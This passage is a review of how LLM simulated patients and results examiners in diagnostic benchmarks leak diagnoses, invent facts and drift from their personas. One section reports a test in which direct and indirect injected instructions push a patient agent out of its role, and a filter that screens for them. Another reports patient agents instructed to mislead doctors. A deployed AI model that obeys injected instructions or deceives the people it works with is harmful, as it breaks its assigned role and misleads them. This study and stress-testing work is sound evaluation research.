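The most obvious cause is that the patient agent has the information. *GraphDx* (Tan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests diagnostic agents in a simulator called ClinicSim, which puts the patient's complete clinical profile into the patient agent's instructions. Written rules tell the agent not to reveal the profile unless the doctor asks and never to "directly reveal the true diagnosis". Those rules are the only protection, and the word "directly" arguably permits hints.

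Sometimes a simulated patient's record states the diagnosis by accident. Liao and colleagues found this in their 50 hospital cases. GPT-4, playing the doctor, was right in 64 per cent of these cases, compared with 53 per cent of 150 cases from medical exams, where it had to work out the answer. The two sets differ in other ways too, so the leaked diagnoses may explain only part of the gap.

Chen and colleagues tested how a simulated patient's access to the medical record affects what it reveals. In each of 100 cases, they asked the patient six deliberately improper questions, requesting the diagnosis, test results or the complete medical record. A single patient agent with the full record disclosed privileged information in 47.2 per cent of its replies. The rate fell to 5.7 per cent in their strictest design, which uses ClinVerse's split patient and adds a self-check of each reply.

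Some of that 5.7 per cent may not be leakage. The talking agent in the strict design had no test results, so it probably made up any that it stated. Chen and colleagues also identified disclosures by searching for words, without a clinician's judgement, which can produce false positives.

Training probably also contributes. Developers train chat models to give helpful, complete answers, and someone who asks an assistant a vague question usually wants everything relevant. A patient agent has to do the opposite. Premature disclosure was also the most common failure among the simulated customers in UserProxyBench, which suggests that the habit isn't specific to medicine. The effects of training and prompt are hard to separate, because a typical patient agent has been trained to answer completely and also has a patient record in its prompt.

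Gao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *MedEasy*, a training system for medical students, warn that a simulated patient may also agree too readily with a learner's suggestion. Suppose the doctor asks the bus driver, "Could this be a clot?" If he knows his diagnosis and says yes, he confirms it. If he doesn't know it but says yes to be agreeable, he makes the doctor's guess look like evidence, even if the guess is wrong.

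### What ClinDEF's audit can show

In the clinicians' audit of ClinDEF, Tang and colleagues found that the diagnosis leaked in two of 200 cases. That is too few to fix the rate precisely. The simplest 95 per cent confidence interval would run from −0.4 to 2.4 per cent, which makes no sense because a rate can't be negative. Wilson's interval works better for rare events. With an observed rate p̂ in n cases, its limits are

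[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n),

where z = 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence. For p̂ = 0.01 and n = 200, this gives

(0.0196 ± 0.0168) / 1.0192,

or roughly 0.3 to 3.6 per cent. Each doctor agent in the main experiment saw 1,500 cases. At the lower limit, the patient or the examiner would have given away the diagnosis in about 4 of them, and at the upper limit in about 54.

The interval accounts only for chance in the choice of cases. It does not account for leaks the clinicians missed, and their procedure made subtle leaks more likely to be missed. Tang and colleagues combined the five clinicians' readings by majority vote, so a case counted as a leak only if at least three clinicians said so. If each clinician independently has a 70 per cent chance of noticing a leak, the majority will catch it 84 per cent of the time. If the leak is subtler and each has only a 30 per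 cent chance, the majority will catch it just 16 per cent of the time, even though at least one clinician will notice it 83 per cent of the time. For an audit of leakage, it would be useful to know how many cases at least one clinician flagged.

The larger limitation is that the clinicians counted only direct disclosure of the diagnosis. Of the bus driver's five replies, they would certainly have flagged "I've got a pulmonary embolism", and probably the one suggesting embolism or pneumonia. They would have passed the other three, in which he gave the D-dimer result, mentioned the testosterone and recited his whole record. Their separate check for medical coherence would not have caught these either, because true facts are still coherent when a patient reveals them too early.

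ClinDEF's reply format may also reveal too much. The patient agent must first judge whether the doctor's question is relevant to its disease, then begin its reply with a positive or negative tag. If the doctor agent sees the tag, it may get a hint that no real patient could give. For example, if the doctor asks about recent travel and the patient says, "I flew home last week," a positive tag would suggest that the flight matters.

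The audit also covered short, ordinary consultations. The doctor agents averaged between four and eight turns, some of which they used for tests, and they had little reason to ask patients for the diagnosis. Chen and colleagues' patients, who were asked that kind of question, leaked far more often. The models and scoring methods differ, so the two rates aren't directly comparable. ClinDEF's figure supports only the claim that GPT-5, under these instructions and without pressure from the doctor, seldom names the disease.

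### Matching the answer to the question

To count premature disclosures, an auditor has to know what information each question entitled the doctor to hear. Liao and colleagues worked this out in 2024 for their State-Aware Patient Simulator (SAPS). The models they used are long out of date, but the method still applies.

SAPS classifies what the doctor has just said in up to three steps. A language model first labels it as a question, advice, a demand for a physical action, talk about something else or the end of the consultation. The model then labels questions and advice as specific or vague. If they are specific, a last step checks whether the patient's record contains an answer and copies out the relevant passage. Including the opening of the consultation, which needs no classifying, there are ten classes, each with its own rule for the patient's reply.

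| What the doctor does | What the patient may say |
|---|---|
| Opens the consultation | The main complaint, briefly |
| Asks a specific question that the record answers | The matching information |
| Asks a specific question that the record does not answer | A denial, or that he is unsure |
| Asks a vague or very broad question | A request for a more specific question |
| Advises a test or treatment with a result on record | That result |
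| Advises a test or treatment with no result on record | That he will follow the advice, but no result |
| Gives vague advice | A request for more specific advice |
| Demands a physical action | A reminder that the consultation is online |
| Changes the subject | A reminder to return to the medical problem |
| Ends the consultation | Nothing |

The model that writes the reply gets the copied passage, the rule for that class and the conversation so far, but not the rest of the record. When the doctor asks the bus driver about his legs, this model would get the line about the swollen calf but nothing about testosterone.

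Liao and colleagues added the rule for vague questions after noticing that doctor agents could get more information from the patient by asking such questions repeatedly. This rewarded the opposite of what the test was meant to encourage.

Three of their six measures concern how much the patient reveals, and all three compare words. Let r be the patient's reply, g the passage that answers the question, and M the whole record. Precision(r, x) is the share of the reply's words that also appear in the text x, and Recall(r, x) is the share of x's words that appear in the reply. For each question, the measures are

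- Accuracy = Recall(r, g), for questions the record answers;
- Passive = Precision(r, M) − Precision(r, g), for the same questions;
- Cautious = Precision(r, M), for questions the record does not answer.

Each score is then averaged over all questions of that type. Accuracy measures whether the patient gave what the doctor asked for, while Passive measures how much else from the record the patient revealed. If the bus driver's reply about his legs has 20 words, of which 15 appear somewhere in his record and 9 in the line about his calf, his Passive score is 0.75 − 0.45 = 0.30. If he had talked only about his calf, it would be close to zero. Higher scores therefore mean more leakage, although Liao and colleagues describe Passive the other way round.

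Like a search for fixed words, these scores miss paraphrases such as "I do a bit of gym juice". They can also count a harmless "No, I have no fever" as a leak because it shares common words with the record. The scores are more useful for comparing simulators on the same questions than for estimating how often a patient leaks information.

To make that comparison, Liao and colleagues took 50 more hospital cases and had GPT-4 write ten rounds of dialogue for each, including questions of every type. Human reviewers corrected the answers and the classes, which left 4,000 test questions. Several language models and a group of people acting as patients then answered them.

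SAPS came closer to the human actors than the other simulators did, and it beat plain GPT-4 on all six measures. Its scores also varied less from round to round than the actors' did. It was slightly worse than people at classifying what the doctor had said, and every disclosure depends on that classification. SAPS may reveal too much of the record if it mistakes a broad question for a specific one, and it withholds an answer the doctor should have received if it makes the opposite mistake.

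People who act as patients also volunteer information and forget their instructions, so a simulator could match them closely and still reveal too much. SAPS's consistency is arguably better evidence of role adherence than its resemblance to the actors, because patients in an exam must behave the same way every time.

### Forbidden disclosures in a Japanese virtual patient

A broader definition of leakage gives a much worse result than ClinDEF's. In *Robustness of a Large Language Model (LLM)–Based Virtual Patient*, Harada (2026) tested a patient agent for Japanese students learning to take a history. The agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and played five invented patients, one each with pneumonia, pulmonary embolism, heart failure, COVID-19 and tuberculosis.

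Each case came with 10 to 12 facts that the student should obtain and four or five items that the patient must not reveal too early. The forbidden items included the diagnosis, test results, facts meant only for the examiner and conclusions about treatment. A script sent the patient the same ten questions in every interview on a given case, and a program searched the replies for the expected facts and the forbidden items.

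Harada ran 100 interviews, 20 per case, under each of six conditions. One used clean questions and another added typing errors. In the "direct" condition, the student's question ended with an instruction meant to push the patient out of its role. In the "indirect" condition, the instruction was in a note attached to the question, as if another program had supplied it. The last two conditions repeated the direct and indirect ones with a simple filter that cut off suspicious text before the patient agent saw it.

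| Condition | Case fidelity | Share of facts given when asked | Forbidden disclosures per interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean questions | 0.947 | 0.946 | 0.60 |
| Typing errors | 0.941 | 0.823 | 0.64 |
| Direct instruction | 0.098 | 0.077 | 0.03 |
| Direct instruction, filtered | 0.945 | 0.942 | 0.61 |
| Indirect instruction | 0.946 | 0.952 | 0.60 |
| Indirect instruction, filtered | 0.944 | 0.940 | 0.60 |

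Case fidelity is an F1 score, which combines the share of expected facts that the patient gave with the share of its statements that matched the case. With clean questions, the patient was accurate and answered nearly everything, but it also disclosed something forbidden an average of 0.6 times per interview, although nobody was trying to trick it.

Harada's confidence intervals show how those leaks were spread across interviews. With clean questions, the average was 0.60 leaks per interview over 100 interviews, with an interval of 0.502 to 0.698. The interval can be that narrow only if 60 interviews had exactly one leak and 40 had none. The same calculation gives 60 leaking interviews in both indirect conditions and in the filtered direct one, and 60 or 61 with typing errors.

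Chance is unlikely to have produced the same number so many times. More likely, three of the five cases leaked in all 20 of their interviews and the other two never did. The questions were fixed, and Harada ran the model at a low temperature, which makes its replies vary little. If so, the leak rate reflects five case scripts more than 100 separate interviews, and another five cases could give a very different rate. Someone should also read the transcripts, because a search rule that wrongly flagged one stock sentence in each of three cases would produce the same pattern.

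The 60 per cent leak rate therefore may not hold for patient agents in general, and newer models may well do better. But the study does show that a patient agent can get almost every fact right and still break its disclosure rules. A benchmark that checked only whether the agent's statements agreed with the case would have rated this one as excellent.

### A silent patient never leaks

The patient with the lowest leak rate in Harada's table also performed worst. When the student's question included a direct instruction, forbidden disclosures fell from 0.60 to 0.03 per interview, but the patient also gave only 8 per cent of the facts it was asked for. Harada concludes that leakage counts need to be read together with fidelity and coverage, the share of a case's facts that come out in the dialogue.

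A rough calculation supports this. The five cases have an average of 11 target facts each. With clean questions, the patient gave about 10.4 of them and leaked 0.60 forbidden items, which is about six leaks per 100 facts. Under the direct instruction, it gave about 0.85 facts and leaked 0.03 items, which is between three and four leaks per 100 facts. The second rate is based on only three leaks, so the difference between the rates means little. The patient had mostly stopped talking about the case, and there is no good evidence that it had become more discreet.

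The other automatic checks did not detect the collapse. They recorded no refusals, requests for clarification or departures from the patient role in any condition. A patient that gives 8 per cent of its history is clearly not playing its part, so whatever it said instead fell outside all three definitions.

Coverage alone is just as misleading, because a patient who immediately recites the whole record scores 100 per cent. Suppose a script asks the bus driver for ten facts. One version of him gives all ten but mentions the testosterone too early. Another gives seven and leaks nothing. A third says "I'm not sure" every time. The second and third tie on leakage, and the first scores highest on coverage. Using both scores makes it easy to spot that the third is useless, but choosing between the other two depends on which facts are involved. If the second doesn't mention his swollen calf, a competent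 doctor could miss the clot.

Coverage is a fair measure of the patient only if every patient gets the same questions, as in Harada's script. When a doctor agent chooses its own questions, coverage also measures the doctor. In Liao and colleagues' hospital cases, SAPS played the patient for every doctor, but GPT-4 drew out 39 per cent of the patient information and the weakest doctor drew out 22 per cent. For free conversations, an auditor can instead calculate the share of properly requested facts that the patient gave.

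The disclosure rules also lower coverage. Medical schools teach students to begin with open questions, but under the rule in *The Dialogue That Heals*, an open question about symptoms brings out only the main complaint. The doctor then has to ask separately when the pain started, where it is and how bad it is. If the number of turns is limited, this leaves fewer for questions about the patient's medicines or travel, so fewer facts come out even when the patient follows its instructions perfectly. Coverage figures from simulators with different rules are therefore not comparable, even when the cases and the doctor agent are the same.

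A simulated patient can be made to leak less without refusing legitimate questions. Chen and colleagues' strictest design refused 84.7 per cent of the improper questions, compared with 10.0 per cent for the single agent with the full record. To check whether it had become too guarded, they examined 393 questions put to the patient in 98 ordinary consultations with a Qwen model as the doctor. Few of the replies contained words of refusal, and in most of those the patient was unsure about a symptom or a medicine. Only two of these replies involved a request for a diagnosis or result that the patient did not have.

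This is encouraging, but a search for refusals misses patients who answer but leave something out. Gao and colleagues list both omitting a requested detail and disclosing information too early as faults of simulated patients. If the doctor asks the bus driver whether his legs are swollen or painful and he says only, "They're a bit sore," he has answered the question without revealing his swollen calf.

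Low coverage would not show that the patient was withholding information either. The same Qwen model obtained only 14 per cent of the available patient information in ClinVerse's main evaluation, where key facts count for more than background. But it asked an average of only about four questions in each of the 98 consultations, which could explain most of the low coverage. To find out whether the patient was also holding back, someone would have to check the reply to each of the 393 questions against the facts requested.

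## Patients that invent facts or lose their persona

A patient agent can withhold information until the doctor asks for it and still give a false answer. The bus driver with a blood clot in his lung might say that he is coughing up green phlegm, although his record mentions no cough, or deny that his calf is swollen. If the doctor asks, "When did the fever start?" he might accept the false premise and answer, "Last night." All of these answers are fabrications because the case record does not support them.

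A simulated patient can also lose his persona while getting every fact right. Suppose his role is a frightened man who rambles and mixes up dates. If by turn eight he lists his symptoms in order, with a date for each, he has drifted towards the calm, articulate patient that language models tend to play by default.

### Gaps in the record

No case record answers everything a doctor might ask. The bus driver's record, for example, doesn't say whether he slept badly last night or whether his father had heart trouble. A designer can tell the patient to say "I don't know", to deny anything the record doesn't list, or to make up an answer. Tang and colleagues chose the last option for ClinDEF, so a patient that makes up an answer there is fabricating but still keeping to its role.

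Kyung, Chung and colleagues (2025) defend this choice in *PatientSim*. They argue that if the patient keeps saying "I don't know", doctors can usefully ask only about what the designer wrote down. They let their simulated emergency patients improvise, then measured how much the patients made up. A language model checked each informative sentence in the dialogues against a 24-item patient profile and noted anything the profile didn't contain.

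Across eight models, 32 to 49 per cent of informative sentences added something that was not in the patient's profile. Of the sentences that dealt with something in the profile, 2 to 6 per cent contradicted it, and the smallest models did worst. Four clinicians rated the plausibility of Llama 3.3 70B's additions at an average of 3.91 out of 4.

Plausibility is a weak test for invented details in a benchmark, though, because they are harmless only if they have no bearing on the diagnosis. Green phlegm, for example, is plausible in a man who is short of breath, but it would point his doctor towards pneumonia.

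Improvised answers can also differ from one run to the next. In *Clinician-Grounded Quality Assurance for AI-Assisted Psychiatric Intake*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) first put each patient's whole story in a prompt, but in pilot tests the patient invented and revised its medical history during the interview. They then built a version that looks up relevant memories in a fixed bank before each reply. Over 16 interviews with two simulated patients, this version deviated on two of 20 profile fields. One patient mentioned drinking wine occasionally, although its profile specified no alcohol. The other, whose profile didn't mention whether it had had psychotherapy, described past psychotherapy in one session and denied it in two others.

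Either answer about psychotherapy would have been acceptable by itself, but giving interviewers different answers defeats the purpose of a standardised case. No clinician reported a factual inconsistency, but each had interviewed only one patient, once. An auditor would have to compare several runs of the same case to notice the discrepancy.

### Asking about things that never happened

Ordinary consultations may contain few questions that lead a simulated patient to invent facts. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) therefore tested the simulated psychiatric patients in *MentalHospital* with prepared questions, or probes. They drew 20 cases from a collection of 1,193 hospital records and wrote 12 probes for each, so every version of the patient gave 240 replies.

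The probes came in three types. Open-recall probes are open-ended questions about the patient's experience, such as "What has been happening?" Targeted-fact probes are questions about one detail, such as when a symptom began or how often it occurs. False-premise probes are questions based on something the record doesn't support. For the bus driver, one example is "How much blood have you been coughing up?", and the right answer is that he hasn't coughed up any.

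Several language models matched the replies to the records. Two of the measures are simple shares:

coverage = expected facts that the patient gave correctly / all expected facts,

precision = clinical facts stated that the record supports / all clinical facts stated.

The hallucination rate measures how often the patient introduced unsupported symptoms, events or explanations. Three clinicians also rated realism from 1 to 5 without knowing which version they were reading.

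| Version of the patient | Coverage | Precision | Hallucination | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt with the record | 72.40% | 86.10% | 7.80% | 2.12 |
| With instructions on manner | 72.40% | 85.72% | 9.04% | 4.12 |
| With selective memory | 84.83% | 91.64% | 4.52% | 3.55 |
| With both | 88.91% | 93.27% | 3.08% | 4.17 |

The instructions on manner, which describe how this particular patient shows symptoms, nearly doubled the realism score but did not make the patient more accurate, so a clinician could not have judged its facts by how convincing it seemed. The selective memory, which retrieves only information on the topic the doctor has raised, improved all three measures of accuracy.

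Acting a part may also lead simulated patients to invent more facts, since the hallucination rate in the table rose from 7.80 to 9.04 per cent when Yang and colleagues added manner alone. But if the rate counts replies, the increase is about three replies in 240, and the rate fell when they added manner to the version with selective memory.

Mansouri and colleagues have better evidence of a conflict between manner and accuracy. In VeriSim, they increased the severity of two communication problems together, such as poor memory and limited medical vocabulary, from none to the third of four levels. The share of utterances faithful to the record fell from 99.6 to 93.3 per cent, even though a checker was screening the replies. They suggest this might happen because a model told to be confused may add "my leg hurts too" for effect.

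Even the best MentalHospital patient had a precision of 93.27 per cent, so nearly 7 in 100 of the facts it stated lacked support. Its hallucination rate was lower, at 3.08 per cent, presumably because that rate counts wholly new claims but leaves out some wrong details. The rate is also an average over all three types of probe. If a third of the probes had false premises and all the hallucinations came from those, the patient would have accepted about 9 per cent of them.

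### Two audits by clinicians

The audit of *GPAgentBench-2K* covered 32 complete consultations in which GPT-4o-mini played the patient. Each of the 16 models that played the doctor appeared in two, one with a standard persona and one with a patient who had poor recall, was disoriented, or both. Two senior physicians found 96.9 per cent of patient turns consistent with the source record and 87.5 per cent of dialogues true to the assigned persona. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.98 on consistency and 0.81 on persona.

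The audit's 96.9 per cent for factual accuracy is per turn, while its persona figure is per dialogue, so the patients may not have been better at facts than at persona. If factual errors were independent, a patient who spoke five times would get through a whole dialogue without one about 85 per cent of the time. The 96.9 per cent is also somewhat inflated, because the physicians had to pass greetings and other turns without clinical content.

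The simulated patient kept its persona in 28 of 32 dialogues (95 per cent confidence interval about 72 to 95 per cent). This figure combines easy and hard roles. A patient with good recall and a clear head behaves much like a language model does by default, so drift from that persona would be hard to see. If all four failures came from the 16 difficult personas, the simulated patient kept only three quarters of those.

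In VeriSim, a physician and a nurse found no violations in 93.3 per cent of 300 conversations and at least one in the other 20. They checked whether the patient had mentioned a symptom outside the record, made an impossible or contradictory claim, or revealed something only a physician would know. One such sentence was enough to fail a conversation. With ten patient replies per conversation and independent errors, about 0.7 per cent of replies would contain a violation, compared with 3.1 per cent of turns in the GPAgentBench-2K audit.

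However, VeriSim's checker helped reduce its patient's hallucinations. When Mansouri and colleagues switched the checker off, the hallucination rate rose from 6.7 to 24.2 per cent. The audit result is therefore weak evidence of how a patient agent with only a prompt would perform.

The checker misses some fabrications because they resemble something true. In its test on 200 labelled claims, it missed eight fabrications, each sharing a drug class or body part with an entry in the record. If the bus driver invented a second chest pain, the checker might well miss it for the same reason.

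### Sliding back to the cooperative patient

Kyung and colleagues found that most of the eight models they tested struggled to play impatient or distrustful patients. They suspect that safety training, which discourages hostile replies, is part of the cause.

A model may also start in character and drift out of it later. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) tracked four models playing people with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) at two levels of intensity. It compared five ways of reminding the models of their role during the conversation. All five slowed the drift, but none stopped it.

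Simulated patients may have good reason to change, so a change in behaviour isn't always drift. *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* (2026) makes this point about simulated therapy. A patient who denies having a problem may reasonably become ready to tackle it over several sessions. But the aggression of a patient with antisocial personality disorder should not fade just because the conversation is long. If it does, the simulated patient has probably slipped towards the agreeable behaviour of the underlying model.

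The same ambiguity arises in a single consultation. Suppose the bus driver distrusts doctors and refuses to talk about the testosterone, then admits to it after some reassurance. He may be following his role or abandoning it, and an auditor can't tell which unless the role specification includes what would persuade him to talk. For traits that should stay fixed, the auditor can score the first and last few turns separately, because a single score for the whole dialogue could hide that the patient started in character and later lost it.

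Simulated patients can also exaggerate their symptoms. In *A Voice-Enabled Virtual Patient System for Interactive Training in Standardized Clinical Assessment* (2025), expert raters interviewed simulated patients with depression and tended to score their symptoms as moderately more severe than the designers had specified. One rater found a patient's behaviour inconsistent at times even though its facts were consistent, a problem that a check against the record would have missed. The rating form in *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses* has separate items for fidelity to the source case and for patient-like communication, so a patient can do well on one and badly on the other.

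### A patient that lies on purpose

Unlike these audits, *MedDialBench* (Luo, Jiang and Wu, 2026) measured how much a false answer harms the doctor's diagnosis, by instructing a patient agent to mislead the doctor.

The study used 85 of the 107 OSCE cases in AgentClinic, keeping those that at least one of its five doctor models could diagnose by talking to a cooperative patient. Each case gave the patient between 8 and 16 facts. The patient could misbehave in five respects: consistency, understanding of health, disclosure, attitude and expression. Each respect had a cooperative, a moderate and an extreme setting.

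A language model wrote a separate script for each kind of misbehaviour in each case. One patient has an inner-ear disorder that causes brief dizziness when he moves his head. Under the withholding script, he doesn't mention that the attack was short or that a change of position set it off. He reveals such facts only after the doctor asks directly, explains why they matter and reassures him. Under the fabricating script, he at first denies vomiting, and he says the attack lasted 10 to 15 minutes when it lasted about three.

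Luo and colleagues had to find a model that would behave this badly. In a pilot with two cases, they had four models play a patient with all five kinds of misbehaviour set to the extreme. They checked for nine specific behaviours, such as concealing night sweats at first. In the case they report in detail, Claude Opus 4.5 showed all nine, Qwen3-Max six, Gemini 3 Pro five and GPT-5.1 two. GPT-5.1 withheld some information but otherwise played a mildly reserved, cooperative patient. If they had used GPT-5.1, the doctors might have seemed to cope well with a lying patient when the patient had not lied.

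They also tried four smaller models, hoping to save money. The best of these managed five of the nine behaviours, and the four models had the most difficulty with incoherence and fabrication.

Luo and colleagues had Qwen3-Max check 100 dialogues from the main experiment, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the patient. It found the assigned misbehaviour in full in 94.3 per cent of the 70 dialogues that called for any, and no unassigned misbehaviour in any of the 100. Checking for unassigned misbehaviour matters as much as checking for the assigned kind, because if patients told to withhold facts had also invented some, withholding would have looked more harmful than it is.

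Despite the perfect score on 100 dialogues, the true rate of unassigned misbehaviour could still be nearly 4 per cent. The judge may also have missed subtle cases, because Luo and colleagues report no human check of these particular verdicts.

### What the lies cost

The main experiment had 17 patient configurations: one cooperative, ten with a single kind of misbehaviour and six with two kinds. Five doctor models (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen 3.5 Plus and DeepSeek V3.2) each handled 85 cases in every configuration, which made 7,225 dialogues. Their average accuracy with the cooperative patient was 78.8 per cent, and the table shows the change from that figure, in percentage points, with misbehaving patients.

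| Respect | Moderate form | Change | Extreme form | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Occasional contradiction | −3.1 | Fabrication | −22.4 |
| Understanding of health | Partial understanding | −5.9 | Complete denial | −10.3 |
| Disclosure | Reluctance | −2.8 | Withholding | −9.9 |
| Attitude | Impatience | −6.6 | Dominance | −8.2 |
| Expression | Vagueness | +0.7 | Incoherence | +2.4 |

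Fabrication was the only misbehaviour that significantly lowered the accuracy of all five doctors. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most accurate with a cooperative patient, but fabrication lowered its accuracy by 30.6 points and it lost first place. Incoherence did no measurable harm, apparently because incoherent patients talked at length and revealed slightly more facts.

When the patient fabricated, doctors heard nearly as much of the real history as usual, but they also heard a false one and often believed it. Coverage fell by only about 6 percentage points, less than the 8 points when the patient withheld facts, so fabrication didn't work mainly by keeping true facts from the doctor. Doctors who asked many questions recovered more of what a withholding patient had hidden, but a fabricating patient misled them about as often as it misled doctors who asked few.

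One case is a partial exception. A patient with a dangerous reaction to an antipsychotic drug invented a headache and a stiff neck, and four of the five doctors diagnosed meningitis. The fifth, Claude Opus 4.6, asked what medicines he took, learned about the drug and made the right diagnosis. More questions can help if one of them uncovers a true fact that the false story can't explain.

The two kinds of misbehaviour did more damage together than their separate effects would predict. If A₀ is the accuracy with a cooperative patient, A_f with a fabricating one and A_w with a withholding one, independent effects would give a combined accuracy of

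A_f × A_w / A₀ = 0.565 × 0.689 / 0.788 ≈ 0.49.

The observed figure was 0.40. The case of the man with the inner-ear disorder shows how this can happen. All five doctors diagnosed him correctly when he only invented facts and when he only withheld them. When he did both, four of them diagnosed a transient ischaemic attack, a brief loss of blood supply to part of the brain. His false account made his attack sound longer than it was, and he withheld the facts that would have corrected it.

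### Accidental inventions and accidental silences

These results suggest that a patient agent may distort a benchmark more by accidentally inventing facts than by accidentally leaving them out. A doctor can ask again about a missing fact but has little reason to question a false one. However, the figures of 22.4 and 9.9 points probably don't apply to accidental errors.

The scripted lies fitted the case, and some together pointed convincingly to another disease. An accidental error is more likely to be a single stray detail. Occasional contradiction may be the experiment's closest match to such an error, and it led to a drop of only 3.1 points, about the same as reluctance.

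Accidental inventions could even raise a doctor's score. ClinDEF's patient is given its diagnosis, so any symptom it invents may well fit the disease. This would give the doctor a clue that wasn't in the case. A patient that isn't given its diagnosis is more likely to invent something irrelevant or misleading. Nobody has yet compared the two kinds of patient.

The withholding in the experiment was also fairly mild, because a persistent and reassuring doctor could get the missing facts. A patient agent that never reveals them could do much more harm. Harada's patient gave almost none of its history under a direct instruction, so any doctor would have had to guess.

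The total loss also depends on how often each error occurs, so an auditor needs to count both accidental fabrications and accidental silences. If each fabrication caused a loss of 22.4 points and each silence a loss of 9.9, silences would cause the same total loss once they were about 2.3 times as common.

Luo and colleagues used one patient model throughout and left out physical examinations and laboratory tests. In a benchmark with a results examiner, a test might expose a false story. The bus driver's invented phlegm would matter less if the doctor saw the clot on his CT scan, but it could also lead the doctor to skip the scan.

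### Lapses that appear only in conversation

A patient agent usually knows far more medicine than the person it plays. If an agent playing a bus driver explains that sitting still for ten hours lets blood pool in the legs, it is correct but shows knowledge that its role doesn't include. Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska (2026) call this competence leakage in *Too Smart for Its Own Good?*. They studied it in simulated schoolchildren, which trainee and working teachers use for practice.

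One of these children, Raphael, always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger in each column, so he works out 325 − 74 as 351. A teacher asked him how many apples would be left if she took 30 from 325. To stay in role, he should have written it down and got 315, but he gave the correct answer, 295. He also explained exactly what was wrong with his method, which he isn't supposed to know.

Xu and colleagues examined 130 conversations between teachers and simulated children in three lessons. Human annotators had already found at least one lapse in each conversation, so the sample can't show how common lapses are. The simulated children knew or understood too much in 44, 79 and 66 per cent of the lapses in the three lessons.

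They then took situations from two of the lessons in which a child had known too much and tested whether the lapse would happen again. Each model answered the teacher's question in four settings. In the first, it saw only the question, reworded if necessary to make sense. In the second, its instructions included the earlier conversation as text. In the third, it received that conversation as a normal exchange of turns. In the fourth, it played the child from the beginning, while another model adjusted the teacher's lines to fit its answers.

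| How GPT-5.3-chat met the question | Subtraction lesson | Science lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 61.7% | 21.6% |
| Conversation in the instructions | 90.0% | 47.1% |
| Conversation replayed as turns | 88.3% | 37.3% |
| Conversation played afresh | 70.0% | 33.3% |

The percentages show how often GPT-5.3-chat, which had produced the original lapses, broke its role again. The question alone produced the fewest lapses here and in four of the five model configurations overall. A test of single questions would have missed some of the lapses that occurred in conversation. Xu and colleagues suggest that a conversation places competing demands on the model, which has to respond helpfully to the teacher while maintaining the child's mistakes.

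The size of the gap is uncertain, partly because the sample is small. The percentages fit 20 subtraction cases and 17 science cases, each run three times. The choice of cases also favours the result, because each lapse first occurred in a conversation that two of the settings then replayed to the model. The replayed turns may have contained earlier lapses for the model to copy. When the model played the whole conversation from scratch, the gap in the subtraction lesson shrank from more than 26 points to about 8.

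These were children learning arithmetic and science, and nobody has run the same comparison on simulated patients. But the pressures are similar, since a doctor also keeps asking for explanations that the patient shouldn't be able to give. MentalHospital's 12 probes are partly protected from this problem because they form a short conversation, but they follow a fixed plan regardless of what the patient says.

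Letting the model think for longer didn't reliably help. GPT-5.5 broke the child's role slightly less often on single questions with high reasoning effort than with none, but more often in all three conversational settings.

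## Examiners that supply results and examiners that give marks

A CT scan can expose a patient's false story only if the results examiner, the agent that reports the scan, keeps to its role.

Tan and colleagues give the results examiner in their simulator a very short role specification. The examiner must return only the exact result requested from the patient's profile. If the profile doesn't contain that result, the examiner must write the one most consistent with the patient's condition. It may not diagnose, interpret or make conversation. An examiner can follow all these rules and still distort the test.

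### What an order covers

If the doctor says, "Let's run some bloods," and the examiner replies with the bus driver's raised D-dimer, the examiner has chosen the test for the doctor. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark around a results examiner called the gatekeeper. It refuses vague requests, so a doctor has to order a "CBC" (a complete blood count) rather than "blood work".

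An examiner can also wrongly withhold results by reading orders too literally. *Ask WhAI* (2025), a study of how agents in medical roles form beliefs about a case, has a laboratory agent that holds a list of hidden results and releases one when an order could plausibly have produced it. An order for a lumbar puncture, for example, also gives the protein level in the spinal fluid, even if the doctor never mentions protein. The designers first tried approximate matching of test names, then left the decision to a language model. Doctors no longer need to know the exact name in the list, but an auditor can no longer find every lapse by comparing orders with results, because someone has to judge what each order covered.

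The rule against interpretation has a similar problem, because the record may already contain interpretation. One of the hidden results in *Ask WhAI* is a brain scan report that describes a mass and says it suggests a blockage of the fluid around the brain. Radiologists often write this way. An examiner that copies such a report word for word invents nothing but still passes on someone else's reasoning. Whoever writes the role has to decide whether to remove such conclusions from the stored reports.

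Some formats add interpretation to the results. ClinDEF's examiner puts a positive or negative tag in front of each result, as the patient does with its answers. A sample in the instructions gives a normal heart tracing the positive tag, so it isn't clear what the tag means. *KlinikeBench* (2026), a benchmark of clinical tasks, stores 132 prepared answers to requests for studies. Two of them are statements that the study is not indicated, which is a judgment of the doctor's choice rather than a result.

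### When the record has no result

The bus driver's record has no heart tracing. If the doctor orders one, the examiner can say that it isn't available or make one up.

"Not available" sounds neutral, but it can be a clue, because real doctors decided which tests went into the record. Suppose the doctor thinks a heart attack and a clot equally likely. If 98 per cent of heart-attack records contain a tracing and 80 per cent of clot records do (both figures are invented), a missing tracing is

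0.20 / 0.02 = 10

times as likely with a clot. The doctor has learned a great deal from a test that nobody performed.

In pilot studies, Nori and colleagues found that many of the requests from physicians and models concerned details that the published cases did not include. Answering "Not Available" showed the doctor which lines of inquiry departed from the expected approach and discouraged reasonable alternatives.

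The problem is worse when case records contain few findings. The reporter in *Strong Reasoning Isn't Enough* can return only stored findings, and the paper's dermatology cases average fewer than three examination findings each. A doctor who orders a fourth test will usually get nothing useful, even if the test is sensible.

Made-up results avoid that clue but create other risks. An examiner that doesn't know the diagnosis may mislead the doctor by reporting a normal tracing for a man whose heart is under strain. An examiner that does know it may report the textbook pattern of right-heart strain, which many patients with a clot in the lung don't have. That result would be hindsight, meaning information that exists only because the examiner already knows the diagnosis.

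ClinDEF's examiner must also report a "normal" result for any test that has nothing to do with the disease. Real patients often have abnormal results that turn out to mean nothing, such as a slightly raised liver enzyme. An examiner that follows this rule never reports such results, so a doctor can treat every abnormal result as a sign of the disease.

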